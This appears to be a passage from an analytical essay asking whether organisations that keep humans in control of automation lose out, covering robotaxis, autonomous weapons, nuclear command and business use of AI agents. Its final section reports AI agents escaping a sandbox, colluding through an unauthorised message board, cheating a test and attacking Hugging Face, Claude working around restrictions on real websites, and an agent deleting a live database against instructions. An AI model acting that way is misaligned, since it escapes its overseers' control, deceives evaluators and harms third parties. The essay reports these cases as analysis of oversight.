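Even if caution did cause Waymo's success, it was caution about when and where to deploy. How a company rolls out its system is a separate choice from how much autonomy it finally grants, and Waymo's cars have no driver at all. Tesla sold its software to customers early and widely but left a person responsible for watching it, so for years that software had less autonomy than Waymo's cars.

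Waymo's record therefore doesn't show that a company can keep a human in the loop and win, and in taxis it probably can't. If a driver costs $25 an hour and carries two fares in that time, a company with a driver in every car has to recover $12.50 more per ride than a driverless rival, which is enough to lose most customers. The competitive-pressure claim is right about taxis once driverless cars are safe enough for regulators to allow them, but wrong if it means that a company has to remove the driver sooner, because Waymo took eleven years to do so and still leads.

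Keeping a person at the wheel was not always the careful choice either. In the early 2010s, Google let employees try a system that drove on highways while they supervised. Cameras showed them looking at their phones, and one fell asleep, so Google dropped the idea and worked on cars that would need no driver. Uber's operator in Tempe also stopped paying attention, and IIHS warns that monotony and too much trust still make drivers inattentive when they supervise such systems.

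People at Waymo do keep some control over the cars. Remote staff helped cars in California about 162,000 times in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly once every 200 miles, according to Hubbard. People also decide which streets the cars may use, when service in a city is ready for the public, and when to take the cars off the freeway, though they don't approve each turn.

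## Did armed forces that held back from autonomous weapons lose?

The United States gave up several weapons that would have searched for targets on their own, and there is no sign that a rival beat it as a result. War should be the strongest case for the competitive-pressure claim, because no regulator can make an enemy keep people in charge. However, navies do need automatic defences against missiles, because a crew may have only seconds to respond. In Ukraine, people still chose most targets in late 2026, although jamming was pushing both armies to leave more of each attack to software.

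### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each one. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on such weapons, sorts weapons by how much control a person keeps. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person chooses the target and the weapon only makes sure it hits. A supervised autonomous weapon chooses its own targets while a person watches and can stop it. Nobody can intervene after the launch of a fully autonomous weapon.

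A weapon's autonomy depends on whether a person picks its specific target, not on how intelligent the weapon is. A missile that dodges threats on its way to a ship is semi-autonomous if a sailor picked the ship, while a cruder device that circles over an area and attacks any radar it detects is fully autonomous.

Most military drones are remote-controlled by a person who watches the video and decides what to attack, so an army that buys them has adopted a new technology without giving it much autonomy. In September 2026, Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that drones carried out about 95% of strikes on the battlefield (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). That figure shows how much armies depend on drones, but not how many of the drones chose their own targets.

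### Defence against missiles

A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last mile in about five seconds. If several arrive together, nobody has time to approve each shot. The American Phalanx, a ship's gun that entered service in 1980, can therefore detect incoming missiles and shoot at them by itself. The Aegis system on American warships and the land-based Patriot also have automatic modes. People decide in advance which kinds of threat these systems may attack, and then supervise them.

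Leaving the automatic mode off can be disastrous. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx gun was on standby, so it had no chance of stopping the missiles. It might have failed even in automatic mode, because the ship's structure partly blocked its line of fire. In January 2024 the Phalanx on another American ship, USS Gravely, shot down a missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement when it was about a mile from the ship.

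Navies that lacked automatic defensive guns could adopt them after a loss. In 1982, during the Falklands War, an Argentine missile destroyed the British warship HMS Sheffield. Britain won the war and fitted Phalanx guns, which can find and fire at incoming missiles automatically, to a new aircraft carrier within months.

Scharre counted at least 30 countries with supervised autonomous defences, and according to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, about 40 armed forces have used autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. As in the fastest kinds of trading, the systems had to act too quickly for a person to approve each action. But armed forces have kept this autonomy narrow. The systems protect ships, vehicles and bases, and generally shoot at missiles, rockets and aircraft instead of people. Their supervisors are close enough to disable them physically if they stop responding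 to commands.

### The Patriot deaths of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that Iraq fired at coalition forces, and the missiles harmed no coalition soldiers. The same batteries shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and an American F/A-18, killing its pilot, Nathan White. An American F-16 also fired on a Patriot battery. These mistakes were three of the twelve engagements involving Patriots, a share that army investigators called unacceptable.

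The Patriot worked roughly as designed. Tests had shown that it could mistake an aircraft for a missile, but nobody had corrected the fault or taught the crews about it. Electromagnetic interference may also have created a false missile on the radar. In both shootdowns, a person had to order the system to fire, or at least ready its launchers. Investigators found that crews had learned to trust the system "without question", so having a human in the loop gave little protection.

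The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which meant changing the software, displays and training. John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on the response, argued in 2017 that people are bad at supervising a machine that seldom fails, and that the army still did not train its crews well enough to do it. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the chances for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. It recommends that the Pentagon certify designs before awarding contracts.

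The deaths led the Pentagon to look for more human control over the Patriot, but the United States kept using the system, which had worked against every ballistic missile. More than a dozen other countries have bought it. There is no sign that looking for more control left American forces more exposed, though they faced few large missile attacks in the following years.

### Weapons that the United States gave up

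From 1982 to 1994 the US Navy had a version of the Tomahawk missile that could fly to an area, search for Soviet ships and attack one without further orders. The Navy never fired one in combat. Bryan McGrath, a retired officer who had trained on the missile, told Scharre that it was "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". The target ship could move a long way before the missile arrived, and the missile could not reliably tell a warship from a merchant ship. The risk of hitting the wrong ship might have been acceptable in an all-out war with the Soviet Union, but hardly in a smaller conflict. McGrath also didn't want to waste an expensive missile on empty sea.

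The Soviet Union had already broken up when the Navy retired the anti-ship Tomahawk, so it could not take advantage of the missile's absence. The Navy did later fall behind in range, because China built anti-ship missiles that could reach farther than American carrier aircraft while the Navy relied on the Harpoon, which could fly only 67 nautical miles. The Navy's newer Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile can fly up to 500 nautical miles and avoid threats by itself, but a person chooses the ship it will attack. The Navy could therefore close much of the gap without bringing back the old Tomahawk's autonomy. When Scharre asked McGrath what he most wanted in a future missile, McGrath chose a communications link, so that people could send the missile new information in flight.

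In the 1990s, the United States began developing the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), a weapon that would have searched for enemy tanks, but the Pentagon cancelled it before it entered service. Tanks are harder to find than radars, which can be located by their transmissions, and Scharre thinks armed forces hesitate to give much freedom to a weapon that isn't very intelligent. This may explain the cancellation, though cost may have mattered too. American forces destroyed Iraq's tanks in 2003 without LOCAAS, but Iraq was too weak an opponent for that war to show how much the weapon would have helped.

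The X-47B, an experimental drone that flew between 2011 and 2015, took off from an aircraft carrier, landed on one and refuelled in the air without a pilot. It carried no weapons, but many people expected it to lead to a stealthy combat drone. Instead the Navy chose to develop the MQ-25, a drone that refuels other aircraft. The Navy said it did this because fighter jets were spending too many flights refuelling each other. Scharre adds that many officers resisted giving combat jobs to machines, even though Congress wanted a combat drone and China's missiles made a longer-range aircraft useful.

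This is the most likely of the three decisions to have helped a rival. China displayed a stealth combat drone, the GJ-11, at a parade in 2019. The US Air Force has since returned to the idea, and two prototype drones meant to fight alongside piloted jets flew in 2025. But the United States has not fought a major navy or air force since any of these decisions, so we can't tell whether the delay would make it lose a battle.

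### Israel's Harpy

Israel went ahead with a fully autonomous weapon. The Harpy is a loitering munition, a weapon that flies over an area until it finds a target. It can search for enemy radars for two and a half hours and attacks one without a person approving the target. An American missile designed for the same kind of target stays in the air for about four and a half minutes, so someone has to know where the radar is before launching it.

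Israel sold the Harpy to Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey, and China reportedly made a copy, but most other armed forces built nothing similar. When Scharre wrote his book, the technology had existed for decades and he knew of only one such weapon still in use. If the technology had given its owners a decisive advantage, we would expect far more countries to have copied it, as they copied automatic missile defences.

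Israel gave operators more control over the Harpy's successor, the Harop, by adding a communications link that lets them choose the target. This makes the Harop useful against more kinds of target, because a person can recognise things that a simple sensor can't. In 2004 the United States, Israel's main ally, objected to Israeli work on China's Harpys, and it restricted some military cooperation with Israel until the two governments settled the dispute.

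### Who gains from a new military technology?

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that who benefits from a military innovation depends on "adoption capacity", which is whether an armed force has the money to buy the technology and the ability to reorganise itself to use it. Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and reorganisation, so few countries have operated them well. Suicide bombing costs little, but militant groups with long-established methods were less likely to adopt it than younger groups.

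The theory suggests that the danger of adopting an innovation late depends on what the innovation requires. If it is merely expensive, a rich country can wait and buy it later. If it requires a new kind of organisation, even a rich country may fail to catch up after buying the equipment, as happened when GM tried to adopt Toyota's methods. The theory also predicts that cheap drones will spread widely, including to weak states and armed groups.

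General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, have many uses and keep improving for a long time. Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue in *Engines of Power* that such technologies take decades to transform armed forces, because each use needs further inventions, new skills and reorganisation. Factories first used electric generators in the 1870s, but the full effect on manufacturing productivity came only in the 1920s. Armies and navies took up electricity over a similar period, for searchlights, telephones, radio and aiming guns. By 1914 about half of Britain's battle fleet had electrical systems that fired a ship's guns together from a central point.

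Russia was the first country to jam enemy radio in combat, in 1904. But its electrical industry was weak, and its armed forces could not take full advantage of electricity. Russia's electricity production per person didn't reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Ding and Dafoe compare electricity with submarines, which appeared at about the same time but had few uses outside war. They expected a country's electrical industry to matter less for a single weapon of that kind.

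On this account, an army that delays one autonomous weapon loses little, while a country without a strong AI industry may fall behind for decades. Horowitz has suggested that AI might instead narrow the gaps between countries, because companies develop it and commercial technology spreads easily, but he also gave reasons why it might not, including the cost of computing power. Ding and Dafoe reply that a country can buy a technology without making full use of it. Their evidence comes mainly from electricity, and armies can copy software faster than they can build power stations. But retraining officers and changing how units fight will probably still be slow.

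Both theories are about adoption. A country with excellent AI companies and well-organised forces could benefit from AI in logistics, intelligence and maintenance while still requiring people to approve every attack.

### Nagorno-Karabakh

In 2020 Azerbaijan defeated Armenian forces in a 44-day war over Nagorno-Karabakh, a region Armenians had controlled since the 1990s. Azerbaijan had armed drones from Turkey and loitering munitions from Israel, while the Armenian side had little comparable. Azerbaijan published many videos of its drones destroying tanks and air defences, and some observers concluded that drones had made tanks obsolete.

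Antonio Calcara and four colleagues disputed this in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022). They argue that air warfare is a contest between hiding and finding, and that a capable defender can detect, jam and shoot down drones, as it can other aircraft. The Armenian side had mostly old air defences, badly suited to stopping drones. Azerbaijan also spent more than three times as much on its armed forces as Armenia in 2020, and its infantry had to capture the key town of Shusha in close fighting.

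Drones clearly helped Azerbaijan by finding targets for its artillery and destroying a lot of equipment themselves. But we can't tell from one war whether the Armenians would have held out with more drones, or with better air defences and no drones. Azerbaijan had been richer for years without winning back the territory, which supports the view that its new drones were decisive, but its other purchases and training also changed the balance.

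In September 2023 Azerbaijan took the rest of Nagorno-Karabakh. More than 100,000 Armenians fled, and the unrecognised Armenian republic there soon ceased to exist, though Armenia itself survived. This is one of the heaviest losses any late adopter of automation has suffered, but the Armenians lost mainly to remote-controlled weapons. People flew the Turkish drones and chose their targets, and an operator can do the same with the Harop. Fortune (2021) mentions reports that Azerbaijan also used autonomous munitions, but there is no evidence that these decided the war.

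### How much autonomy is there in Ukraine?

In June 2025 Ukraine attacked bombers at air bases deep inside Russia with drones it had smuggled into the country. Ukraine said some of the drones used AI to find and strike their targets after losing their signal. At about that time, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged that neither side was using AI drones on the battlefield at scale, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI to find*. By January 2026 both sides had drones that sometimes completed the last seconds of an attack on their own, according to *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), Newser's summary of a New York Times article.

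Usually, an operator picks a target on the screen and software steers the drone over the final stretch. This makes the weapon semi-autonomous in Scharre's sense, because a person chose the target. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration and human oversight as critical when drones attack. In September 2026, the Ukrainian news agency УНН still reported in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* that the technology could not fully replace the operator. Neither army publishes the share of attacks in which software chose the target, so outsiders cannot give a reliable percentage.

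Jamming is the main reason to give software more control. A remote-controlled drone needs a radio link, which an enemy can block. Suppose an operator hits the target in 50% of attacks when the link holds, while software working alone hits it in 30%. If jamming breaks the link in 10% of attacks, the operator succeeds in 45% overall, which is still better than the software. If jamming breaks it in 60%, the operator succeeds in only 20%, and the software is better even though it has not improved. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS paper, estimated that drones with autonomous navigation hit their targets about 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 10% to 20% for drones that people steered throughout.

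Armies have also found ways to resist jamming while keeping a person in control. In 2024 Russia began using large numbers of drones connected to their operators by a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming can't affect. By October 2026 Russia had also put live cameras on long-range attack drones and linked the drones in a network, according to *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026). This gave operators more control over weapons that had previously flown to fixed coordinates. Jamming therefore gives armies a reason to adopt any weapon that still works when a simple radio link fails, and autonomous weapons are only one kind.

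### The attacks on Kyiv

Russia attacked Kyiv with autonomously guided drones in December 2026. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia began developing the technology in 2023 and that some of its designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* reports that jamming around Kyiv blocks drones that depend on satellite navigation or radio, but not autonomous ones. UNITED24 Media has links to the Ukrainian state, and its source, Serhii Beskrestnov, advises Ukraine's president on military technology.

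Beskrestnov also said that when jamming throws these drones off course, some may keep looking for a target until they run out of fuel, while others may strike wherever they are, according to *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report. On 3 December a jet-powered drone hit a shopping centre in a residential district and killed at least four people. Another killed a person in a block of flats.

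The US Navy did not want to fire its autonomous Tomahawk partly because it might hit a merchant ship. A government that cares little about killing civilians in an enemy city has much less reason to hold back from using an autonomous drone, because the drone's mistakes harm other people, as a careless company's mistakes can.

Still, autonomy has not made these drones unstoppable. Ukraine's commander-in-chief said on 6 December that his forces were shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). Russia had recently sent 60 to 65 of them at Kyiv within 48 hours, so about a dozen would get through at an 80% interception rate. The commander called even this situation awful. Ukraine also depends on imported missiles to shoot the drones down (Stanovych, 2026, *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv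 now strike wherever they happen*). These drones are also faster than earlier ones, so autonomy is only part of what makes them dangerous.

### How fast the two armies copied each other

Russia and Ukraine have usually copied each other's successful ideas within a few months to two years. Ukrainian units were early to use small racing-style drones as weapons, and Russia soon produced them in huge numbers. Russia introduced fibre-optic drones, and about a year later Ukraine was widely using its own. Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for drones in 2024, and Russia announced in November 2025 that it had done the same.

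Defenders also adapt, which shortens any advantage further. Scharre gives the early example of a torpedo Germany introduced in 1943 that steered towards the sound of a ship. The Allies responded by towing noisy decoys behind their ships, and Germany then improved the torpedo's sound detection.

If an army can copy a weapon in a year, it can survive being behind unless the war ends first or its losses in that year are too great. Ukraine and Russia had time to catch up because neither could defeat the other quickly, while the Armenians in Nagorno-Karabakh had only 44 days before the war ended.

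It is also hard to tell how much drones of any kind have contributed to success in Ukraine. An expert quoted in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* attributes Ukraine's improved defence partly to better use of drones, but much more to combining them well with infantry and artillery. We would expect this from Horowitz's theory, since an army gains less from owning a new weapon than from learning to fight with it. The war may soon become a harder test of autonomy. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has said AI might take the lead in combat decisions by 2027.

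### American policy and the Replicator programme

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, permits autonomous weapons and does not require a person to approve every attack. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them. Supervised defences such as Phalanx are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews in an urgent military need. The policy therefore lets the armed forces respond to competitive pressure, but makes named officials responsible for the decision to do so.

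In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, mainly to deter China. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* applies the competitive-pressure claim to a war over Taiwan, arguing that the United States needs fully autonomous weapons to help defend the island because Chinese jamming could make human control impossible.

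Replicator had about $1 billion to spend over two years but delivered hundreds of systems by its deadline instead of thousands. Press reports blamed unreliable drones, slow production and software that had trouble coordinating equipment from different makers. *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, says the plan fell short of expectations and contrasts it with Russia, which made 1.5 million drones in a year, according to its president. Most of Russia's drones were not autonomous, so the comparison is about industrial capacity. China had not attacked Taiwan by late 2026, and nobody knows whether the shortfall made an attack more likely.

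Competition can also lead a government to tighten its control over the companies that build weapons. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, argue that governments need the expertise of private companies but fear losing control of what those companies make. Fast technical change encourages a government to leave companies alone, while a strong foreign rival makes it less willing to do so. The paper traces American policy on autonomous weapons from cooperation with companies, through voluntary rules and an attempt to build more expertise in government, to strict regulation. A government may therefore allow weapons more autonomy while allowing the companies that make them less, a tension that has also appeared in AI companies' disputes with defence ministries.

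### Who decides to launch nuclear weapons?

The reason to save time is strongest in nuclear war, because a missile can travel between Russia and the United States in about half an hour, leaving a president only minutes to decide whether to launch. Yet nuclear powers have kept people in charge of that decision. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet leaders considered a system that would retaliate automatically if an attack killed them, but built one that left the final decision to officers in a bunker.

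With nuclear weapons, a mistake would do far more harm than any delay. In September 1983 a Soviet computer indicated that the United States had launched five missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged this to be a false alarm. Suppose a warning system that could launch missiles by itself had a one in 1,000 chance each year of producing a convincing false alarm. The chance of it starting a nuclear war by mistake over 50 years would be about 5%.

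Speed also matters much less when the slower side can still respond after an attack. Nuclear powers hide some of their missiles in submarines, and an enemy that strikes first can't be sure of destroying them. A country can therefore take time to check a warning and still retaliate.

The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to keeping people in control of nuclear decisions. The American and Chinese presidents agreed on the same principle in November 2024. A year later, a United Nations committee approved a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia opposed it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Their votes suggest that both prefer to avoid international rules on the subject, but don't mean that either wants a computer to launch its missiles.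 At later talks in Geneva, many participants repeated that only people should make nuclear decisions, according to the Arms Control Association (2026).

### The UN talks

Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* reports that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, has compared military AI to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country is better off using autonomous weapons whatever its enemy does, even though both would be safer if neither used them. The comparison fits when autonomy gives a real advantage, as it does against jamming, but it fits the autonomous Tomahawk badly because the Navy had its own reasons not to fire it.

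Land mines show how such an agreement can work and also weaken. Mines explode without anyone choosing the victim, though they don't search for targets. More than 160 countries have joined the 1997 treaty that bans mines designed to kill people, but the United States, Russia and China never did. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five countries that border Russia (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) decided to leave the treaty. They had accepted the ban for years while they felt safe, which fits Milner and Solstad's finding that foreign threats make governments more willing to accept a technology.

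Countries have found it even harder to agree on autonomous weapons. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted negotiations on binding rules to start by the end of 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed such negotiations at a conference in Geneva that November. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the proposal, which it could do alone because the 128 countries in the underlying treaty decide by consensus. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that activists also blamed the United States for opposing stronger language.

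The conference instead agreed to work on a possible accord by 2028. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that countries may propose binding or optional rules. Activists at the talks said that armed drones able to strike targets independently had already appeared in a few conflicts, though not yet in large numbers. Armies may therefore decide whether to use them widely during the two more years of talks. Even a binding treaty would be hard to enforce, because a weapon such as the Harop can look the same from outside whether or not a person has to approve its target.

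## What has happened so far to organisations that gave AI agents more or less autonomy?

By late 2026, many programmers were letting AI agents work without approving each action, while most other businesses had barely started to use agents. Nobody has yet shown that a firm sells more, or lasts longer, because it stopped approving an agent's actions. The worst known failures happened at the AI companies themselves, and California is suing one of them. Where firms still require approval, people often approve actions without checking them, even with no pressure from competitors.

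### How many firms use AI agents?

The share of firms that use AI depends on which firms a survey counts. The US Census Bureau surveys employers of every size. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tracks the Bureau's results, and *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) breaks them down by firm size. The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* reports figures from Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) that leave out firms with fewer than ten employees. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

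| Firms | When | Share using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| American employers | November 2025 | 17.3% | Kent Applied |
| American employers | September–October 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| American employers with 250 or more staff | Up to October 2026 | 40.7% | Willison |
| British firms with ten or more staff | 2026 | 35% | The Next Web |
| Firms in four countries | Published in early 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |

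Most of these firms use AI as an assistant. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 117,000 responses from American firms to a Census Bureau survey in the winter of 2025–26. Two-thirds of the firms with AI used it only to help people with their tasks, not to replace any tasks. More than half used it in three or fewer parts of the business, most often in sales and marketing. Only about one in ten of the firms contacted replied, so the true figures may differ. In Britain, the ONS found that in June 2026, 18% of firms with ten or more staff used large language models, the technology behind most AI agents.

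Agents were much rarer in a survey of 3,500 firms by the British government's technology department, DSIT, between February and May 2025. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* reports that 16% of the firms used AI and that 7% of those used agents, or about one firm in 90. That share has probably grown since. It was also uncertain at the time, because few of the people researchers later interviewed had heard the term "agentic AI".

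Banks and other financial firms have gone further. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy. "Autonomy" here could cover both an agent that sorts documents and one that moves customers' money. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) finds that financial firms use AI mainly for internal work, such as automating office processes.

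Attitudes also seem to change quickly. The share of chief product officers in a trade survey who refused to give agents meaningful autonomy fell from 98.3% in August 2025 to 63.3% in November (PYMNTS, 2026). The drop may partly reflect different respondents, or a different idea of what "meaningful" means.

### How often does a person approve what an agent does?

The best academic evidence comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed the developers of 86 working or pilot systems and interviewed 20 teams. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Three-quarters of the teams relied mainly on people to judge the agent's work. Many released their agents to their own employees first, because mistakes there did less harm and someone was available to catch them. The paper concludes that organisations deliberately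 gave up some capability to keep control.

The teams had time for this because few of them needed instant answers. Two-thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and interviewees said that even these agents were ten times as fast as people. If a job takes a person 100 minutes and an agent 10, a firm that adds a five-minute check still finishes more than six times as fast as before. A rival that skips the check finishes in two-thirds of the time, which would matter when racing to make a trade but much less when preparing an insurance form overnight.

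Pan and colleagues found many participants through their own professional networks. They studied systems that had survived long enough to reach users, so companies that gave an agent too much autonomy and then abandoned it are mostly missing. The study also ended in November 2025, and agents have become much more capable since.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 leading agents, found six business products whose agents often start work when an email arrives or a database changes, and carry out the task with no person involved. People set the triggers and limits beforehand, as a broker does with an order-checking system.

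The most detailed figures on what people allow AI agents to do come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed nearly a million tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message). About 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, seemed irreversible. Nearly half of all the calls were for software engineering, where people can usually test a change and undo it. Anthropic's own model made these judgements, without information about whether anyone reviewed the work later.

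People also grant more autonomy with experience. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced approving actions in advance with watching and stepping in, one of the less demanding checks that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to survive competition.

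Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them, though it has a commercial reason to think so because it sells them. If it's right, many firms weren't using an available advantage in early 2026, and competition had not yet forced them to use it.

### Do firms that use AI perform better?

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise output by 0.8% over the next three. If firms with AI outgrew firms without it by only that much every three years, the firms without it would take about 800 years to fall from half of a market to a tenth. However, the executives' forecasts are guesses made before the models of late 2026 existed.

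According to DSIT, 75% of British firms with AI said it had made their workforce more productive, but 77% had seen no change in revenue and 12% had seen an increase. Most had used the technology for a year or less, so some may still have been in the early dip of a productivity J-curve. The Richmond Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026), based on responses from more than 700 American executives, also finds that labour productivity rose on average, but firms' experiences varied widely.

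*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that, in American census data, firms that use AI more broadly tend to perform better. This is only an association, and good management could explain it, as it could in the research on factory robots. None of these surveys can show whether firms without AI are more likely to fail, because firms that have closed don't respond.

Like the robot studies, these surveys measure adoption, not autonomy. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) comes closest to measuring autonomy separately. In auto mode, the user no longer has to approve the agent's actions, because a second AI system checks each one and blocks those that are risky. Among business customers, users of auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests, which are packages of changes to a program's code.

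Anthropic did not assign customers to auto mode at random, so the most active programmers may have switched it on first. More changes also don't always mean more useful work. But if auto mode did raise useful work by the full 25%, a firm could get the same work from a fifth fewer programming hours. That would save 2% of total costs at a firm where programmers account for a tenth of them, and 10% at a software company that spends half its budget on programmers. The software company's competitors would therefore have a much stronger reason to respond.

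Some firms already feel they have no choice but to adopt AI. When DSIT asked why firms were interested in AI, 65% said efficiency and only 12% mentioned competition. But in longer interviews, many firms that used AI gave competition as their main reason, and one large company called AI "imperative to survival". These users tended to believe that most businesses already had AI, when only 16% did, so a firm can feel competitive pressure from rivals that haven't adopted it.

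### Firms that brought people back

In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person. It went public that September at a valuation of about $15 billion.

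Klarna kept its AI assistant, which it said in November 2025 was doing the work of more than 850 people. It had reduced the assistant's autonomy only for customers who wanted a person to handle their problem, and it seems to have lost little by doing so.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision faster. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The staff's union said calls were increasing and managers had to help answer them. In August the bank apologised and let the workers keep their jobs. It kept adopting AI, and in early 2026 it hired its first chief AI officer to expand its use of the technology, according to CIO Dive.

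Both companies could reverse course because they still had, or could quickly hire, people who knew the work. They are also large and profitable enough to survive a bad decision in one department. A small firm that had dismissed its only experienced bookkeeper might find it harder to go back.

### What has autonomy cost?

Many of the mistakes agents make hurt the people who gave them permission. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, which programmers call "YOLO mode". In 31, including a few where automatic approval was also on, the agent's request for approval didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. Because the researchers collected only failures, these numbers don't show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

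An agent's mistake may harm the customer more than the company that made the agent. In July 2025 an agent from the programming company Replit deleted a customer's live database after he told it to change nothing. Replit apologised and separated its customers' test databases from their live ones. Two months later, investors valued the company at $3 billion.

The most serious incident so far harmed a company that had not chosen to use the agents at all. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability when they escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers then worked at OpenAI for a total of six days to find out why. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared in August. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.)

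Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, summarises the findings. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately communicated through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the test, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their false results. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR, their main motive seemed to be to learn how OpenAI was scoring them.

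Such a test relies on isolation instead of human approval, so once the isolation failed, nobody could refuse the next action. OpenAI was not trying to win a customer by removing human approval, although the rush to build better models may have affected how carefully it prepared the test.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that the company misled the public about safety and knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards. He wants a judge to declare OpenAI a public nuisance, order it to change its practices and make it give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He calls the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, 2026,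 *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified, and pointed to the safeguards it had strengthened and the independent reports it had published. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, so OpenAI is right that the problem is widespread. It is therefore hard to tell from these incidents whether caution helps, because no leading company has clearly avoided them.

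The case was less than three weeks old in early December, and nobody knows what it will cost OpenAI. A small penalty would barely change the company's incentive to take such risks.

Anthropic reduced its own agents' autonomy after a different set of incidents. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), it reported that Claude had acted on real websites in ways its staff had not intended, including sites run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the effects minimal, but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. Tests without the internet are less like real use, so they may miss the behaviour that worried the company. But the suspension covers tests, not the products that bring in revenue, so rivals can't easily take advantage of it.

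### AI developers that held back

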